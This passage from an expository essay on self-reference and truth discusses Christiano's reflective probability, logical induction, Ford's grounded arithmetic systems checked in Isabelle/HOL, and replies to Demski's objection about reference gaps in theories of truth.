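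- Suppose P(G) is greater than 1/2. The reasoner is then certain that it is greater than 1/2, so G is certainly false and P(G) is 0, which is also a contradiction.

So P(G) is exactly 1/2. The condition applies only to intervals that extend a little on both sides of this value. It makes the reasoner certain that P(G) is between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for any narrower interval around 1/2, but not that P(G) is exactly 1/2. The reasoner still gives a probability of 1/2 to the claim that P(G) is slightly below 1/2. Requiring certainty about exact values would make the reasoner certain that G is false and bring the paradox back.

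To prove that such a P exists, Christiano and his colleagues paired each probability function P with the set of functions that give probability 1 to everything the reflection condition requires for P. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some function belongs to its own set, but it does not provide a way to compute the function.

Another weakness is that P cannot satisfy Gaifman's condition, under which confidence in a general statement depends only on its instances. For each k, the reasoner is certain that its probability for G is within 1/k of 1/2. Gaifman's condition would then make it certain that this holds for every k, so that the probability is exactly 1/2 and G is false. Instead, the reasoner must give a probability of at least 1/2 to the claim that its probability for G differs from 1/2 by an amount above zero but smaller than 1/k for every ordinary number k.

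The reasoner also cannot be certain that it satisfies both the reflection condition and the rules of probability. If G is true, the reasoner gives G a probability below 1/2, and by the argument above, no reasoner that satisfies both can do that. Since the reasoner gives G a probability of 1/2, it must give a probability of at least 1/2 to the claim that it fails to satisfy at least one of them, although it satisfies both.

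*Logical Induction* has a computable counterpart, in which the sentence for day n is "today's price for this sentence is below p". The price tends to p as n grows. If it were clearly below p on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be true, and a trader could keep buying shares worth $1 for less than p. If it were clearly above p on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be false, and a trader could profit by selling. Each sentence is either true or false, because a program can compute the price on the day it refers to.

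### Grounded deduction

Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, has tried to make Kripke's idea usable for everyday proofs. Ford (2024), in *Reasoning Around Paradox with Grounded Deduction*, introduced a logic that permits any recursive definition, including "L means not-L". It avoids contradictions by changing some rules of inference. Bobrow, Ford and Milenković (2025), in *Have a thing?*, apply it to numbers in a system called grounded arithmetic, or GA:

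- **Contradiction.** In classical logic, if A leads to a contradiction, then A is false. In GA, one must first prove "A or not A".
- **Implication.** To prove "if A, then B" by assuming A and deriving B, one must also first prove "A or not A".
- **Numbers.** Before using induction to draw a conclusion about the value of an expression, one must prove that computing the expression yields a number. Even "a = a" requires such a proof.

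GA keeps other classical rules, including the equivalence of A and "not not A". A proof by contradiction about the liar would first require a proof that the liar is true or false, and the only apparent way to prove that is by that same proof by contradiction. The same obstacle blocks Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then pigs fly" to prove that pigs fly.

Bobrow and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to check more than 35,000 lines of definitions and proofs about a small core of GA. The core is consistent, can express every computation and proves every formula that is true in its model. This is compatible with Gödel's theorem because truth in the core is much narrower than truth in arithmetic: the core's formulas only state that two computations give equal or unequal results. If such a formula is true, both computations stop, and one can turn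 the record of their steps into a proof. Very weak classical systems prove every true Σ1 sentence for a similar reason.

In *Formalizing Paradoxes in Grounded Arithmetic using Isabelle/HOL*, Srikanth and Ford (2026) proved that the liar, the truth-teller and Curry's sentence have no value. If the liar had a value, computing it would take some finite number of steps. But the computation would first have to reach the liar's own value in fewer steps, and the number of steps cannot keep decreasing forever. The proof is in classical logic, outside grounded arithmetic (GA). Kehrli (2025) built GA itself on Isabelle/Pure, the minimal logic underlying Isabelle. The prototype includes arithmetic functions, tuples and a data type for lists, according to C4DT's *Grounded Arithmetic*.

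General statements are harder. *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) presents a larger system, RGA. In RGA, "for all n, A(n)" is true if the system's own search finds a proof of A(n) for an unspecified n, and false if it refutes A for a particular number. A sentence is true in RGA exactly when RGA proves it, and a program can list the true sentences. Some general statements are ungrounded, meaning neither true nor false, even though RGA proves every instance. Goldbach's conjecture is one of these if it is true but the search never finds a proof of it.

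This narrow notion of truth makes an internal truth predicate possible. Ford (2026), in *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic*, defines one inside RGA for the system's entire language, including general statements. He used Isabelle/HOL to check that the predicate is correct and that RGA is consistent. Sikter's simpler system takes the same approach. Its sentences are programs, and a sentence is true if its program stops, so a program that runs other programs serves as a truth predicate.

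*Idealizing Useful Fictions in Omega Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, August 2026) changes one rule of RGA to recover more of ordinary arithmetic. In the new system, if every instance of a general statement has a certificate that it is decided, then the general statement has one too, whether or not anyone can find the answer. But a program can no longer list the truths, and incompleteness returns. The system can neither prove nor refute its Gödel sentence, which Ford calls a "fiction", although the sentence does have a truth value. One can consistently add any finite number of true fictions as axioms.

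In *Fact and Fiction in Grounded Set Theory*, Ford (2026) finds a similar result for the axioms of set theory. They do not all hold when membership has to be computable, but they hold as fictions in the extended system. If one insists on computation, the continuum hypothesis may have nothing to be about. In a March talk, *Inhabiting Kripke's truth via a working paracomplete formal arithmetic*, Ford (2026) speculated that a program could list all the grounded real numbers and that the different infinite sizes would collapse.

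### Reference gaps

In his 2008 post, Demski objected that Kripke's theory, revision theory and paraconsistent theories all leave "reference gaps". Each lets a language describe its own truths, but introduces further statuses that the language cannot properly describe. Kripke's language cannot express that a sentence is neither true nor false, and the revision theory's cannot express that a sentence is unstable. Demski thought paraconsistent theories could not express that a sentence is true and not also false, though he said he knew less about them.

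The objection applies not only to these three theories but to any theory that can handle arithmetic and gives each sentence exactly one status, such as "true", "false" or "neither". Suppose the language has a predicate that correctly separates the "true" sentences from all the others, and that a sentence is "true" whenever what it states is the case. The diagonal lemma yields a sentence stating that its own status is not "true". If its status is "true", then its status is not "true". If its status is anything else, what it states is the case, so its status is "true". Both cases are contradictory, so every such theory has a reference gap.

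The gap in the probabilistic theory is that the reasoner can be certain only that its probability for G is close to 1/2, not what the exact value is. Christiano did not think this was much of a loss, and likened it to avoiding exact comparisons of rounded numbers when he writes programs.

In his March talk, Ford suggested defining "L is ungrounded" as "neither L nor not-L has a proof". RGA can express this definition but cannot prove every true claim of the form "L is ungrounded". If it could, a program could list the ungrounded sentences as well as the true and the false ones. That program could then decide whether any other program stops by waiting for "this program stops" to appear on one of the three lists.

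Field's work on truth partly fills the gap. He adds a conditional that can define "determinately true", so one can correctly say that the liar is not determinately true. But this creates a new liar, "this sentence is not determinately true", which one can only describe as not determinately determinately true. The series never ends, and no single predicate covers all its levels.

The best reply to Demski is to deny that "neither true nor false" is a real status. That status comes from a model of the language, which we describe from outside in classical set theory. Someone who uses Kripke's language for everything cannot describe it from outside. She should not accept "the liar is not true", because in her language that sentence is the liar. She rejects both the liar and its negation, without asserting that either lacks a truth value.

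A prior can represent this attitude. If she treats A and "A is true" as equivalent, the liar sentence is equivalent to its own negation, and so to the contradiction "the liar and not the liar". A contradiction has probability 0, so the liar and its negation both get probability 0. Christiano's reasoner, by contrast, gives G probability 1/2. P(A) and P(not A) then add up to 1 only if she accepts "A or not A".

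The drawback of this reply is that she can reject ungrounded sentences one at a time but cannot make general claims about them. If Dai's aliens sold her a box that reported which sentences of her language are ungrounded, no formula of that language would define the box's answers.
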